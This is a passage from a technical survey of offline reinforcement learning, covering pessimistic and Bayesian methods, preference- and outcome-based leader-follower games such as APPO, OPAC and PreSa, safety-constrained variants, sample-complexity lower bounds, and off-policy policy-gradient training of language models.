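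All three cases concern absolute pessimism, whereas ATAC's follower minimises the gain over the behaviour policy $\mu$. The objective of a robust MDP with one of these sets does not include the advantage over $\mu$, so ATAC's guarantee of doing no worse than $\mu$ at every $\beta$ does not carry over.

### The case against explicit conservatism

Ni and colleagues describe pessimism as robustness and argue that it is often the wrong goal. Their Bayesian alternative is to weight each plausible environment by its probability given the data and maximise the average return instead of the lowest. The policy can also use what it has observed since deployment, so it can try something uncertain and abandon it if the result is bad.

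Their example has two actions and 100 decisions. Action 0 succeeds half the time, and the data contain nothing about action 1. With a sufficiently large penalty, a conservative learner chooses action 0 every time and has a success rate of 0.50. A simple adaptive policy tries action 1 ten times and then keeps the better action. If action 1 succeeds 90% of the time, this policy averages about 0.90, which is 0.40 more than the conservative learner. If action 1 succeeds only 10% of the time, the policy averages about 0.46, which is 0.04 less.

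Scaling this up requires another defence against inflated values. Their algorithm, NEUBAY, trains 100 models and generates long imagined trajectories, each from a single model. A trajectory of $H$ steps adds up $H$ predicted rewards and uses the critic only for later rewards, with weight $\gamma^H$. At $\gamma=0.99$ this weight is 0.95 after 5 steps but 0.08 after 256, so errors in the critic matter much less. NEUBAY ends a trajectory when the models disagree more than they do anywhere in the dataset. Typical limits are 64 to 512 steps, far more than usual. When Ni and colleagues set a stricter threshold that cut trajectories short, the average score on 12 locomotion datasets fell from 80.1 to 22.5.

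Across 33 datasets, NEUBAY set a new best average score on seven, with three of these gains statistically significant. On each of the four benchmark collections, however, a conservative method had a higher average:

| Benchmark | NEUBAY | Best conservative method that learns a model |
|---|---|---|
| D4RL locomotion | 80.1 | 83.6 |
| NeoRL locomotion | 64.7 | 73.3 |
| D4RL hand tasks | 21.1 | 28.1 |
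| D4RL ant mazes | 28.8 | 64.9 |

NEUBAY was among the best methods on 5 of 11 low-quality datasets and 5 of 7 datasets with moderate quality and coverage, but on only 3 of 15 narrow datasets, which record little beyond one way of acting.

The largest single gain from restoring pessimism also came on narrow data, where an uncertainty penalty raised NEUBAY's score on the medium hopper dataset from 54.2 to 105.8. But penalties made the maze results much worse. Averaged over the 12 locomotion datasets, a small penalty changed almost nothing and a large one reduced the score to 57.4. The best penalty size also differed between datasets, and Ni and colleagues chose settings by running policies in the true environment, which an offline user cannot do.

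The strongest reply to Ni and colleagues' argument is that the benchmarks measure only reward. Trying an unknown action ten times does little harm in a game of chance, but in a hospital it could mean giving ten patients an untested dose. Ni and colleagues themselves suggest bringing back uncertainty penalties where safety is critical.

Averaging over environments also weakens a cost limit. Suppose a policy's cost is 0.1 below the limit under nine of ten equally likely models and 0.8 above it under the tenth. The average is 0.01 below the limit, so the policy passes despite a one in ten chance of a serious violation. An adaptive policy might recognise the bad case and switch to safer actions, but only after incurring some of the cost.

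## 2025 to 2026: a follower that also chooses the reward

The offline methods so far assume that the data include a reward for every step, but many datasets do not. A hospital may know only whether each patient recovered, and a robotics team may have only people's judgements about which of two runs went better. Without step rewards, a learner cannot compute the target $r+\gamma f(s',\pi)$, so it cannot use the Bellman error to constrain the critic. The follower must therefore also choose a reward function, and it picks the least favourable one that still fits the outcomes or comparisons.

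The theory for such data uses undiscounted episodes of $H$ steps. The state includes the step number, $\xi$ is a whole trajectory, and $N$ counts trajectories instead of single steps. The true reward is $r$, and $J_r(\pi)$ is the expected total reward of an episode under $\pi$, which lies between 0 and $H$. Dividing it by $H$ gives a per-step average comparable with the scaled returns used elsewhere. For a candidate reward function $\tilde r$, the total reward along $\xi$ is $\tilde r(\xi)$ and the expected return of $\pi$ is $J_{\tilde r}(\pi)$.

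### APPO: a policy against a reward model

Kang and Oh (2025), in *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, set up a Stackelberg game for data that consist of comparisons. They assume that the probability of preferring one trajectory to another rises with the difference in total reward. Their algorithm, APPO, first fits a reward function $\hat r$ to the comparisons by maximum likelihood. The policy and the follower then solve

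$$\hat\pi\in\arg\max_{\pi}\;J_{r^\pi}(\pi)-J_{r^\pi}(\mu),\qquad r^\pi\in\arg\min_{\tilde r}\;J_{\tilde r}(\pi)-J_{\tilde r}(\mu)+\beta\,\mathcal E_{\rm pair}(\tilde r),$$

$$\mathcal E_{\rm pair}(\tilde r)=\mathbb E_{\xi,\xi'\sim\mu}\Big|\big[\tilde r(\xi)-\tilde r(\xi')\big]-\big[\hat r(\xi)-\hat r(\xi')\big]\Big|.$$

If the fitted model rates one run 3 points above another and the follower's model rates it 5 points above, that pair adds 2 to the penalty.

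The penalty uses an absolute value instead of a square, for much the same reason that A-Crab penalises the average Bellman error. With the absolute value, the follower can understate the best policy's gain over $\mu$ by at most $C_{\rm TR}$ times the penalty, where $C_{\rm TR}$ is the largest ratio of a trajectory's probability under the best policy to its probability under $\mu$. A fixed weight $\beta$ slightly above $C_{\rm TR}$ is therefore enough for a dataset of any size.

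As written, the game requires running $\pi$ to find $J_{\tilde r}(\pi)$. Kang and Oh avoid this by letting the follower choose a critic $f$ and treating

$$f(s_h,a_h)-\mathbb E\big[f(s_{h+1},\pi)\,\big|\,s_h,a_h\big]$$

as the reward. Under this reward the critic has no Bellman error by construction, and the performance difference lemma turns the policy's gain over $\mu$ into an average over recorded states. One function thus serves as both critic and reward model. The policy follows the same exponential update as in ATAC.

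APPO's bound compares the average policy with the best one. Halving the error takes four times as many labelled pairs but 16 times as many unlabelled trajectories, partly because the bound accounts for a policy class that grows with every round. The factor $C_{\rm TR}$ is a more serious weakness. If a coin flip chose between two actions at each of 20 steps in the data, and the best policy is deterministic, $C_{\rm TR}$ is about a million, although no single action is more than twice as common under the best policy as in the data.

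Kang and Oh tested a neural-network version on eight simulated robot-arm tasks from Meta-World, with labels generated from the true rewards. The table gives success rates with 500 comparisons, averaged over five training runs. The middle column shows results for IQL trained with the same kind of reward model as APPO, and the last column shows results for IQL trained with the true rewards.

| Task | APPO | Learned rewards, IQL | True rewards, IQL |
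|---|---|---|---|
| Press a button behind a wall | 64.3 | 0.3 | 56.3 |
| Turn a dial | 81.0 | 61.4 | 75.4 |
| Close a box | 18.2 | 29.1 | 93.4 |
| Sweep | 26.8 | 87.0 | 98.3 |
| Average of all eight tasks | 53.9 | 49.2 | 86.1 |

APPO narrowly had the best average rank of the five preference-based methods, but on individual tasks it could win or lose by a very large margin. Its practical version replaces the expected next value with the value at the recorded next state, which is harmless only when transitions are nearly deterministic.

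### OPAC: one follower for critic and reward

Kang and Oh call coverage of whole trajectories essential, citing a lower bound from earlier work that allows the reward to be any function of a whole trajectory. Ren and Xie show in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* that coverage of states and actions is enough when the return is a sum of step rewards.

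Their main setting has one number $Y_i$ for each trajectory, whose average, given the trajectory, is the true total reward. The algorithm, OPAC (outcome-based pessimistic actor-critic), uses three criteria. The first is the familiar advantage over $\mu$, now summed over steps:

$$L_{\mathcal D}(\pi,f)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\sum_{h=1}^H\big[f(s_h^i,\pi)-f(s_h^i,a_h^i)\big].$$

The second is the Bellman error, with the candidate reward in the target $y_h^i=\tilde r(s_h^i,a_h^i)+f(s_{h+1}^i,\pi)$ and the usual variance correction:

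$$\mathcal E_{\mathcal D}(\pi,\tilde r,f)=\sum_{h=1}^H\Big\{\frac1N\sum_i\big(f(s_h^i,a_h^i)-y_h^i\big)^2-\min_{g\in\mathcal F}\frac1N\sum_i\big(g(s_h^i,a_h^i)-y_h^i\big)^2\Big\}.$$

The third measures how badly the candidate reward fits the outcomes:

$$\mathcal M_{\mathcal D}(\tilde r)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\Big(Y_i-\sum_{h=1}^H\tilde r(s_h^i,a_h^i)\Big)^2.$$

In each round the follower chooses critic and reward together, and the policy then shifts towards the actions that the critic favours:

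$$(f_k,r_k)\in\arg\min_{f,\,\tilde r}\;L_{\mathcal D}(\pi_k,f)+\beta\,\mathcal E_{\mathcal D}(\pi_k,\tilde r,f)+\beta\,\mathcal M_{\mathcal D}(\tilde r),$$

$$\pi_{k+1}(a\mid s)\propto\pi_k(a\mid s)\,e^{\eta f_k(s,a)},\qquad \eta=\frac1H\sqrt{\frac{8\log|\mathcal A|}{K}}.$$

The output $\bar\pi$ is again a uniform mixture of the $K$ policies. Because the follower fits the two functions together, it can shift credit between steps. If a patient's total is 12, the follower can attribute most of it to an early dose or a late one, whichever makes the current policy look worse, provided the same attribution fits the other patients.

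### Why one label per trajectory is enough

The proof extends the decomposition used for ATAC. The shortfall of $\pi_k$ against a comparison policy $\pi$ still consists of a Bellman-error term, a regret term and a pessimism term. One new term appears, for the misfit of the reward:

$$\mathbb E_{\pi}\big[r(\xi)-r_k(\xi)\big]-\mathbb E_{\mu}\big[r(\xi)-r_k(\xi)\big].$$

The data reveal the misfit only on trajectories from $\mu$. The key inequality carries it over to $\pi$. For any function $g$ that adds up a term for each step,

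$$\big(\mathbb E_\pi[g(\xi)]\big)^2\le H\,C^\pi\,\mathbb E_\mu\big[g(\xi)^2\big],$$

where $C^\pi$ is the largest density ratio for states and actions at any step.

For example, suppose $\mu$ flips a coin at each of 20 steps, and a reward model overrates the action that $\pi$ takes by $e$ and underrates the other by $e$. Along a recorded trajectory the errors partly cancel, so their total is typically $\sqrt{20}\,e\approx4.5e$. Along $\pi$'s trajectory they add up to $20e$, which is only 4.5 times larger, even though that trajectory is a million times more likely under $\pi$ than under $\mu$.

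Let $\mathcal E$ and $\mathcal M$ be the Bellman error and the misfit with unlimited data. This inequality and its counterpart for single steps bound the Bellman-error and misfit terms together by

$$\frac{2H(C^\pi+1)}{\beta}+\frac\beta2\big(\mathcal E+\mathcal M\big).$$

The follower could have chosen the true reward and the true value function, for which both penalties are zero. Its actual choice therefore satisfies $L(\pi_k,f_k)+\beta(\mathcal E+\mathcal M)\le L(\pi_k,Q_r^{\pi_k})$. This inequality absorbs the terms in the bound that are multiplied by $\beta$, so the remaining terms, apart from regret, sum to at most $2H(C^\pi+1)/\beta$.

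With $N$ trajectories, sampling adds errors of order $\beta H^3\Lambda/N$ and $H^2\sqrt{\Lambda/N}$, where $\Lambda$ is the logarithm of the class sizes divided by $\delta$. The best $\beta$ is of order $\sqrt{C^\pi N/\Lambda}/H$. If the reward class contains $r$, and the critic class is realisable and complete for every candidate reward, then with high probability

$$J_r(\pi^\star)-J_r(\bar\pi)=\tilde O\!\left(H^2\sqrt{\frac{C^{\pi^\star}}{N}}+\frac{H^2}{\sqrt K}\right),$$

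where $\tilde O$ leaves out logarithms.

The proof above also gives ATAC a rate of $N^{-1/2}$ when $\beta$ grows like $\sqrt N$, with the reward known and the policy class fixed. Zhu and colleagues had attributed ATAC's slower rate of $N^{-1/3}$ to its squared Bellman error, but OPAC's penalty is squared too, and the difference comes from $\beta$. Their example of slow learning sets $\beta$ to order $N^{2/3}$, which makes $\beta/N$ alone of order $N^{-1/3}$. When $\beta$ grows like $\sqrt N$, the bound against the behaviour policy also shrinks as $N^{-1/2}$, so the two guarantees conflict less than ATAC's original analysis suggested.

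Assuming a fixed policy class is restrictive, because the class can grow with the number of rounds $K$, as it does for ATAC. Ren and Xie set $K\ge N$ and count $\log|\Pi|$ among the logarithms that $\tilde O$ leaves out. But $\log|\Pi|$ can grow in proportion to $K$, and with $K\ge N$ the sampling error then need not shrink as $N$ grows. Counting this growth, as Kang and Oh do, makes the best choice of $K$ of order $\sqrt N$ and slows the rate to $N^{-1/4}$.

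The theorem also assumes that $\mu$ chooses each action from the current state alone. Suppose the recorded state is only the day, doctors give each patient either a high dose on both days or a low dose on both days, and every patient's outcome is 1. A high dose might earn 1 on day one and a low dose 1 on day two, in which case high-then-low would earn 2. The rewards might also be reversed, and then high-then-low would earn 0. No amount of such data can distinguish the two cases, yet $C^\pi$ is only 2 because each dose appears half the time on each day. If the state on day two included the previous dose, $C^\pi$ would be infinite, correctly reflecting that no patient in the data received high-then-low.

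### Where the extra factor of H comes from

Ren and Xie prove that no algorithm can improve on $H^2/\sqrt N$ in general. Their proof uses a chain of $H$ steps with two actions at each. One action has an average reward of $(1+\Delta)/2$ and the other $(1-\Delta)/2$, and the learner doesn't know which is which. The transitions are known, and the behaviour policy chooses between the actions uniformly at random, so $C^{\pi^\star}=2$. The label equals $H$ with probability $r(\xi)/H$ and zero otherwise, so its mean is $r(\xi)$.

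Changing one action shifts the label's probability by $\Delta/H$, so learning which action is better takes about $(H/\Delta)^2$ trajectories. With $N$ trajectories, the learner cannot reliably detect a $\Delta$ smaller than about $H/\sqrt N$. If it gets a constant fraction of the $H$ actions wrong, it loses about $H\Delta$, which is $H^2/\sqrt N$ when $\Delta$ is at that threshold. The formal proof applies Fano's inequality, a standard bound on how well data can identify one of many possibilities, to a large set of such chains.

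Reducing the loss to $\varepsilon$ takes about $H^4/\varepsilon^2$ trajectories. The corresponding lower bound with step rewards is $H^3/\varepsilon^2$, and Ren and Xie attribute the extra factor of $H$ to compressing $H$ rewards into one label. A rough calculation for the chain separates the effect of compression from that of noise in the label. The last column sets $H=20$ and $\varepsilon=1$ and ignores constants.

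| What the data record | Noise when judging one action | Trajectories needed | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A noisy 0-or-1 reward at every step | About 1/2 | $H^2/\varepsilon^2$ | 400 |
| Only the sum of those rewards | About $\sqrt H/2$ | $H^3/\varepsilon^2$ | 8,000 |
| An all-or-nothing label with the same average | About $H/2$ | $H^4/\varepsilon^2$ | 160,000 |

To judge one action, the learner compares totals from trajectories with and without it. These totals include the noise from every other step, which adds a factor of $H$. The all-or-nothing label is noisier still and adds another. If each label were the exact expected total, a few dozen trajectories would be enough to determine all 20 choices. A hospital that records a graded measure of recovery could therefore need much less data than one that records only whether patients recovered.

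### Comparisons instead of outcomes

OPAC also works with pairwise comparisons. Suppose that people prefer $\xi$ to $\xi'$ with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\omega[r(\xi)-r(\xi')]}},$$

where $\omega$ measures how sharply they distinguish returns. The only change to the algorithm is that the negative log-likelihood of the comparisons replaces $\mathcal M_{\mathcal D}$.

Comparisons cannot reveal a constant added to every total, but the misfit term in the proof is a difference between $\pi$ and $\mu$, where such a constant cancels. The bound keeps its dependence on $H$, $C^{\pi^\star}$ and $N$, with an extra factor of about $\sqrt{1+1/\alpha}$, where

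$$\alpha=\frac{\omega^2}{2}\cdot\frac{e^{\omega H}}{(1+e^{\omega H})^2}.$$

This factor can be far larger than the rest of the bound. With $\omega=1$ and $H=10$ it is about 210, which multiplies the data requirement by 44,000. The factor is this large because nearly everyone prefers a run that is better by 10, so the comparisons give almost no information about whether the difference is 8 or 10. The corresponding factor in APPO's error is even larger, at about 22,000. When $\omega$ is as small as $1/H$, the exponential growth disappears, but the factor is still about $3H$ because each comparison is close to a coin flip. Comparisons are most informative between runs that differ by a moderate amount.

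### When one failure ruins the outcome

Many outcomes are not sums of step rewards. For example, a proof is valid only if every step is valid, and a trip is accident-free only if no step causes an accident. Ren and Xie model such an outcome as the product of step rewards that are each 0 or 1, and prove that learning can then take on the order of $2^H$ trajectories.

Their example works like a combination lock. A secret code $\theta$ contains one correct action for each of $H$ steps, and the outcome is 1 only if the whole sequence matches. The behaviour policy flips a coin at each step. The proof has three parts:

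- Take the action that the learned policy considers most likely at each step. If this sequence differs from the code anywhere, the policy chooses the correct action there with probability at most 1/2, so its success rate is at most 1/2 and it loses at least 1/2.
- Compare two possible codes. The datasets they produce are identical unless some recorded trajectory matches one of them exactly, which happens with probability at most $N\cdot2\cdot2^{-H}$.
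- When two codes produce nearly identical data, any method must often get one of them wrong. The expected loss for the worse code is therefore at least

$$\tfrac14\big(1-N\,2^{1-H}\big).$$

With $H=30$, the expected loss is at least 1/8 even with 268 million trajectories. The state-action ratio is still only 2, but this does not help because the information is in complete trajectories, where the ratio is $2^{30}$.

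The difficulty depends on success being rare. If $\mu$ chose the correct action 29 times in 30, about 36% of the 30-step trajectories would succeed, and a single success would reveal the whole code. Ren and Xie extend OPAC to some outcomes that are not sums of step rewards, with a bound that depends on how much the outcome changes when those rewards change. Their measure of this difficulty reaches $H2^{H-1}$ for the lock.

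### Adding a follower for the cost

None of these games has a cost. The game below is an extension of the published ones, not a result from any of them. It combines OPAC's joint fitting with WSAC's rectified penalty. Each trajectory has an outcome label for reward and a second label whose average is its total cost $c(\xi)$. One follower fits a reward function and its critic:

$$(f_r^\pi,\tilde r^\pi)\in\arg\min_{f,\,\tilde r}\;L(\pi,f)+\beta\big[\mathcal E(\pi,\tilde r,f)+\mathcal M_r(\tilde r)\big].$$

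The other fits a cost function and its critic, and makes the policy look as costly as the labels allow:

$$(f_c^\pi,\tilde c^\pi)\in\arg\min_{f,\,\tilde c}\;-L(\pi,f)+\beta\big[\mathcal E(\pi,\tilde c,f)+\mathcal M_c(\tilde c)\big].$$

The leader maximises $U(\pi)=L(\pi,f_r^\pi)-\lambda[L(\pi,f_c^\pi)]_+$. The penalty $\lambda$ does not appear in the cost follower's problem, so raising $\lambda$ doesn't make that follower fit the data less closely.

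Assume unlimited data, function classes that contain $r$, $c$ and the true value functions of every candidate policy, and a policy class that contains $\mu$. The pair $(Q_r^\pi,r)$ has no Bellman error and no misfit, so

$$L(\pi,f_r^\pi)\le L(\pi,f_r^\pi)+\beta\big[\mathcal E+\mathcal M_r\big]\le L(\pi,Q_r^\pi)=J_r(\pi)-J_r(\mu).$$

The same comparison with $(Q_c^\pi,c)$ gives $L(\pi,f_c^\pi)\ge J_c(\pi)-J_c(\mu)$. From here the argument for WSAC applies unchanged, except that the gain in reward can be as large as $H$ instead of 1. The leader's best policy $\hat\pi$ therefore satisfies

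$$J_r(\hat\pi)\ge J_r(\mu),\qquad J_c(\hat\pi)\le J_c(\mu)+\frac{H}{\lambda}.$$

The extra loss per step is at most $1/\lambda$, as in the version with step-level data. The result holds for every $\beta\ge0$ and does not require completeness, coverage beyond $\mu$, or followers that recover the true step rewards. A follower that assigns credit to the wrong step can make the policy more cautious, but not worse than $\mu$.

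### What finite data would still require

Part of the finite-sample case follows from OPAC's lemmas. They control the sampling error in $L$, in the Bellman error of the true value function and in the misfit, and they apply to costs after a change of scale. For a leader that solves the game exactly over a fixed policy class, with $\lambda\ge1$, they give

$$J_r(\hat\pi)\ge J_r(\mu)-O\big((1+\lambda)e+\beta\varepsilon\big),\qquad J_c(\hat\pi)\le J_c(\mu)+\frac H\lambda+O(e+\beta\varepsilon),$$

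where $e=H^2\sqrt{\Lambda/N}$ and $\varepsilon=H^3\Lambda/N$. The factor $\lambda$ enters the reward bound because the payoff of $\mu$ is no longer exactly zero on a finite dataset. Random variation can make $\mu$ look slightly more costly than its own records, and the penalty multiplies the difference. With little data, a high penalty therefore endangers reward more than safety.

As with WSAC, an algorithm that alternates between updating the followers and the policy also needs a policy update with low regret for a payoff that penalises average cost over all states. The exponential update does not provide this. A proof must also control the growth of the policy class. A guarantee against the best safe policy instead of $\mu$ would need coverage of that policy, completeness for every candidate reward and cost, and a penalty that starts at the cost limit instead of at the cost of $\mu$.

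For one-step problems, Latham and Moharrami (2026), in *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles*, prove a finite-sample guarantee with two sets of comparisons. They maximise one learned reward, minus a charge $\eta$ for departing from a reference policy $\pi_0$, subject to a minimum level of a second learned reward. For any price $\lambda$, the best policy has a formula,

$$\pi_\lambda(a\mid s)\propto\pi_0(a\mid s)\exp\!\left(\frac{\hat r_1(s,a)+\lambda\,\hat r_2(s,a)}{\eta}\right),$$

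so the algorithm only has to search for one number and needs no regret argument for the policy. A cautious version tightens the constraint by the possible estimation error. With high probability it returns a policy that truly meets the constraint, or else stops without a policy because it cannot certify one. The loss in the objective shrinks like $N^{-1/2}$.

Latham and Moharrami assume that both rewards are linear in known features and that the reference policy gives every action positive probability. Their setting has only one step, so it involves no critics, Bellman errors or division of credit between steps. Their result therefore shows how to handle the constraint, but not the sequential parts of the combined game.

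### Comparisons cannot locate a cost limit

Suppose people compare trajectories by safety, and their choices follow the same logistic model with $c$ in place of $r$. Adding $b/H$ to the cost of every step, for some constant $b$, raises every trajectory's total cost by $b$. Every difference $c(\xi)-c(\xi')$ stays the same, so the probability of every possible dataset does too. But $J_c(\pi)$ rises by $b$ for every policy, so no number of comparisons can determine whether $J_c(\pi)\le0$.

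For the delivery vehicle, comparisons can reveal that a medium trip costs 0.5 more than a slow one, and nothing further. These three cases all fit:

| Cost of slow | Cost of medium | Policies within the limit |
|---|---|---|
| −0.6 | −0.1 | Every mixture of slow and medium |
| −0.1 | 0.4 | Those with medium on at most 20% of trips |
| 0.1 | 0.6 | None |

The difference $J_c(\pi)-J_c(\mu)$ is the same in all three, so the relative game still works when comparisons replace outcomes. Each misfit becomes the comparison loss minus its minimum, which is zero for the true functions, so the proof is unchanged. If $\omega$ is also unknown, the comparisons don't determine the scale of the costs either. They can still show that one policy costs more than another, but not whether the difference is 0.01 or 0.1, and a given value of $\lambda$ no longer has a definite meaning.

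Latham and Moharrami likewise note that their minimum level needs a calibrated scale, whereas a required improvement over the reference policy does not. In their test, they set the minimum 70% of the way from the reference policy's estimated score to the best achievable one, so the requirement is relative in practice.

An absolute limit needs a reference point. Numerical cost labels provide one, because their average estimates $J_c(\mu)$ directly. The penalty can then start at the limit, as in the modified version of WSAC's game. Comparisons don't provide a reference point, so it has to come from another source. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) trains a cost model on offline data, then adjusts it using the share of unsafe trajectories observed while the policy runs. A hospital that cannot try out a policy cannot calibrate the model this way.

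### PreSa: no reward model and no critic

Another kind of anchor is a label that calls each trajectory safe or unsafe, which in effect compares it with a fixed standard. Gong, Varakantham and Kumar (2026), in *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback*, combine such labels with comparisons of reward. Their method, PreSa, learns no reward function, cost function or critic, because errors in these can build up over long tasks. It scores each recorded segment by how much more likely the policy makes its actions than a reference policy does:

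$$\psi_\pi(\xi)=\alpha\sum_t\gamma^t\log\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\rm ref}(a_t\mid s_t)},\qquad\alpha>0.$$

A preferred segment should score higher than the one it beat. A safe segment should score above the average $z$ of all segments, and an unsafe one below it. With $y=1$ for safe and $y=-1$ for unsafe, PreSa minimises the loss on the comparisons subject to

$$\mathbb E\left[\frac{1}{1+e^{-y(\psi_\pi(\xi)-z)}}\right]\ge\delta.$$

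The expectation is the average probability of classifying a recorded segment correctly. A Lagrange multiplier enforces the limit $\delta$. This multiplier is the only adversary, so there is no pessimistic critic.

Gong and colleagues prove that the classification score on $N$ segments is close to its average over the distribution that produced them, with an error that shrinks like $N^{-1/2}$ for suitable policy classes. They conclude with high confidence that a policy that looks safe on the data will stay safe when deployed. That doesn't follow, because the score measures only how the policy treats the recorded actions, not which states it reaches or what other actions it takes.

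The delivery vehicle shows the gap. The reference policy drives slowly on 80% of trips, which the labels call safe, and at medium speed on 20%, which they call unsafe. A new policy keeps slow at 80% and moves almost all of medium's share to fast, which never appears in the data. If $\alpha=1$ and medium's score falls to −20, the average score is −4. Slow is then 4 above the average and medium is 16 below it, so the classification score is about 0.99. The policy passes even a strict limit of 0.95 while driving fast on nearly a fifth of its trips. A pessimistic cost critic would assign a cost to each of those fast trips.

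PreSa was nevertheless often safe on the benchmarks. The first two methods in the table learned from 10,000 pairs of segments with synthetic feedback. Safe RLHF here means learning reward and cost models and then training a constrained decision transformer on them. The last two columns use the true rewards or costs. Each cell gives the reward, then the cost relative to the limit.

| Benchmark | PreSa | Safe RLHF | Imitation of safe trajectories | Constrained decision transformer |
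|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Gym, 10 tasks | 0.22, 0.78 | 0.24, 1.50 | 0.27, 0.63 | 0.52, 1.24 |
| Bullet Safety Gym, 4 tasks | 0.28, 0.29 | 0.53, 1.71 | 0.41, 0.86 | 0.61, 1.00 |
| MetaDrive, 3 tasks | 0.27, 0.44 | 0.39, 1.28 | 0.20, 1.20 | 0.34, 0.60 |

PreSa's average cost was within the limit on all three benchmarks, although it exceeded the limit on three of the 17 tasks. Staying within the limit reduced its reward, especially on the Bullet tasks, where imitating safe trajectories also kept the average cost within the limit and earned nearly 50% more reward. PreSa's advantage is clearest over Safe RLHF, which had the same kind of feedback and exceeded the limit on most tasks.

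Gong and colleagues also collected human feedback on two simulated driving tasks, an intersection and a U-turn. Human evaluators judged 85% of PreSa's behaviour safe, compared with 63% for Safe RLHF and 77% for a method trained on a single preference that combined task completion and safety. Asking about safety separately seems to have helped, but the evaluation used only 30 trajectories per method on each task.

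## 2025 to 2026: leader-follower training of language models

A language model is a policy in the sense defined earlier. The state is the prompt plus the text written so far, and an action is the next token, which is a word or part of one. A complete answer is a trajectory, and an automatic checker or a learned model scores it at the end.

Scoring a program or a web task can take minutes or hours, as Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues (2025) point out in *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*. Developers therefore often train a model partly on answers from an older version of it, which acts as the behaviour policy $\mu$.

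Researchers have proposed followers that control a reward model, the distribution of human preferences, or a second answer to the same prompt. A follower that writes a second answer does not necessarily make the leader pessimistic about its reward.

### The baseline decides where training ends

REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient algorithm, raises or lowers the log-probability of each sampled answer $y$ in proportion to $r(y)-V$, where $V$ is a baseline. If the current policy wrote the answers, the baseline affects only the noise in the updates. If $\mu$ wrote them, it also affects which policy the training reaches. Arnal and colleagues call this second case Asymmetric REINFORCE (AsymRE). It maximises

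$$\mathbb E_{y\sim\mu}\big[(r(y)-V)\log\pi(y)\big].$$

When rewards are 0 or 1, a baseline of $V=0$ trains the model only to imitate successes, while $V=1$ trains it only to avoid failures. Arnal and colleagues argue for a low baseline because a model learns little from another policy's failures, which it might never have produced itself.

They prove this for a single prompt and a policy with a separate parameter for each answer. If $V$ is below $\mu$'s average reward $J_r(\mu)$, training converges to

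$$\pi(y)=\frac{\big[\mu(y)(r(y)-V)-\tau\big]_+}{J_r(\mu)-V},$$

where the number $\tau$ makes the probabilities add up to one. This policy is no worse than $\mu$. If $V$ is $J_r(\mu)$ or more, the policy usually collapses onto very few answers, and it can be worse than $\mu$.

Suppose $\mu$ gives answer A 60% of the time, B 10% and C 30%, with rewards of 0.6, 1 and 0. Its average reward is 0.46.

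| Baseline | Probability of A | Probability of B | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.78 | 0.22 | 0.69 |
| 0.3 | 0.84 | 0.16 | 0.66 |
| 0.4 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.60 |

All three policies improve on $\mu$, but a baseline of 0.4 gives the best answer, B, zero probability. If the new policy generates the next batch of data, B can never return. B overtakes A after four such rounds with a baseline of 0 but needs 49 with a baseline of −10, so a baseline can also be too low.

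### A lower baseline as a pessimistic follower

*Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* shows that lowering the baseline can have the same effect as adding an adversarial reward model. The analysis includes a charge $\alpha$ for departing from a reference policy $\pi_{\rm ref}$, so the return of an answer $\xi$ becomes

$$R_\pi(\xi)=r(\xi)-\alpha\log\frac{\pi(\xi)}{\pi_{\rm ref}(\xi)}.$$

Under the optimal policy, $R_\pi$ is the same for every answer to a given prompt, because a better answer becomes more likely until the penalty cancels its advantage. One can therefore search for the optimal policy by minimising the variance of $R_\pi$ among the recorded answers to each prompt. Policy gradient does exactly this when the baseline is the average $R_\pi$ for the prompt. GRPO, a popular algorithm for training language models, uses a variant of this update.

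Lowering the baseline by $\delta$ adds a push to imitate the recorded answers. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) had also found an imitation term in AsymRE. With $m$ answers per prompt, the shifted update minimises

$$-\alpha\,\mathbb E_{\mathcal D}[\log\pi(\xi)]+\beta\operatorname{Var}_{\mathcal D}\big(R_\pi(\xi)\big),\qquad \delta=\frac{m-1}{2m\beta}.$$

To find the hidden follower, consider a game between the policy and a reward model $\tilde r$:

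$$J_{\tilde r}(\pi)-J_{\tilde r}(\mu)-\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\rm ref})+\beta\operatorname{Var}_\mu(r-\tilde r).$$

The policy maximises this payoff and the reward model minimises it. As in APPO and OPAC, the reward model lowers the policy's reward relative to that of $\mu$, but incurs a penalty for fitting the data poorly. If the reward model moves first, the policy's best response is proportional to $\pi_{\rm ref}(\xi)e^{\tilde r(\xi)/\alpha}$. Substituting this response into the payoff gives the training loss above, up to a constant. Training with a lowered baseline therefore solves the game with the reward model as leader.

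Pessimism requires the opposite order, with the policy as leader. The two orders give the same solution if the policy class is closed under geometric mixing. This means that for any two policies $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ in the class and any $a$ between 0 and 1, the class also contains the policy that gives each whole answer $\xi$ a probability proportional to $\pi_1(\xi)^a\pi_2(\xi)^{1-a}$.

Common policy classes meet this condition when answers are one token long. It may fail for longer answers, because a language model sets its probabilities token by token, whereas the mixture must be normalised over whole answers. One can build a class that meets the condition, but computing its token probabilities requires summing over every possible continuation, and there are $10^{500}$ of these for 100-token answers with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. The paper leaves this problem open, so the equivalence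 remains unproved for real language models.

The analysis also assumes deterministic transitions. This holds for ordinary text generation, because each token is added to the existing text, but not for an agent that gets unpredictable replies from users or websites.

### From all-policy to single-policy coverage

Let $N$ be the number of prompts, $H$ the length of an answer and $B$ a bound on the size of $\alpha\log(\pi/\pi_{\rm ref})$. Let $C_\pi$ be the mean squared density ratio of $\pi$ minus one, summed over steps. Without the shift, the shortfall against the optimal policy is of order

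$$(H+B)\sqrt{\frac{(1+\max_{\pi'\in\Pi}C_{\pi'})\,\Lambda}{N}},$$

where $\Lambda$ is again the logarithm of the size of the policy class divided by the permitted chance of error. The maximum means that the data must cover every candidate policy. With the shift and $\beta=\sqrt N$, the shortfall against any comparison policy $\pi$ is of order

$$\frac{C_\pi+(H+B)^2\Lambda}{\sqrt N},$$

so the data need to cover only that policy. The second bound relies on closure under geometric mixing. Both bounds include the charge $\alpha$ in the return. The shift itself is small: with 10,000 prompts and eight answers each, $\delta$ is 0.0044.

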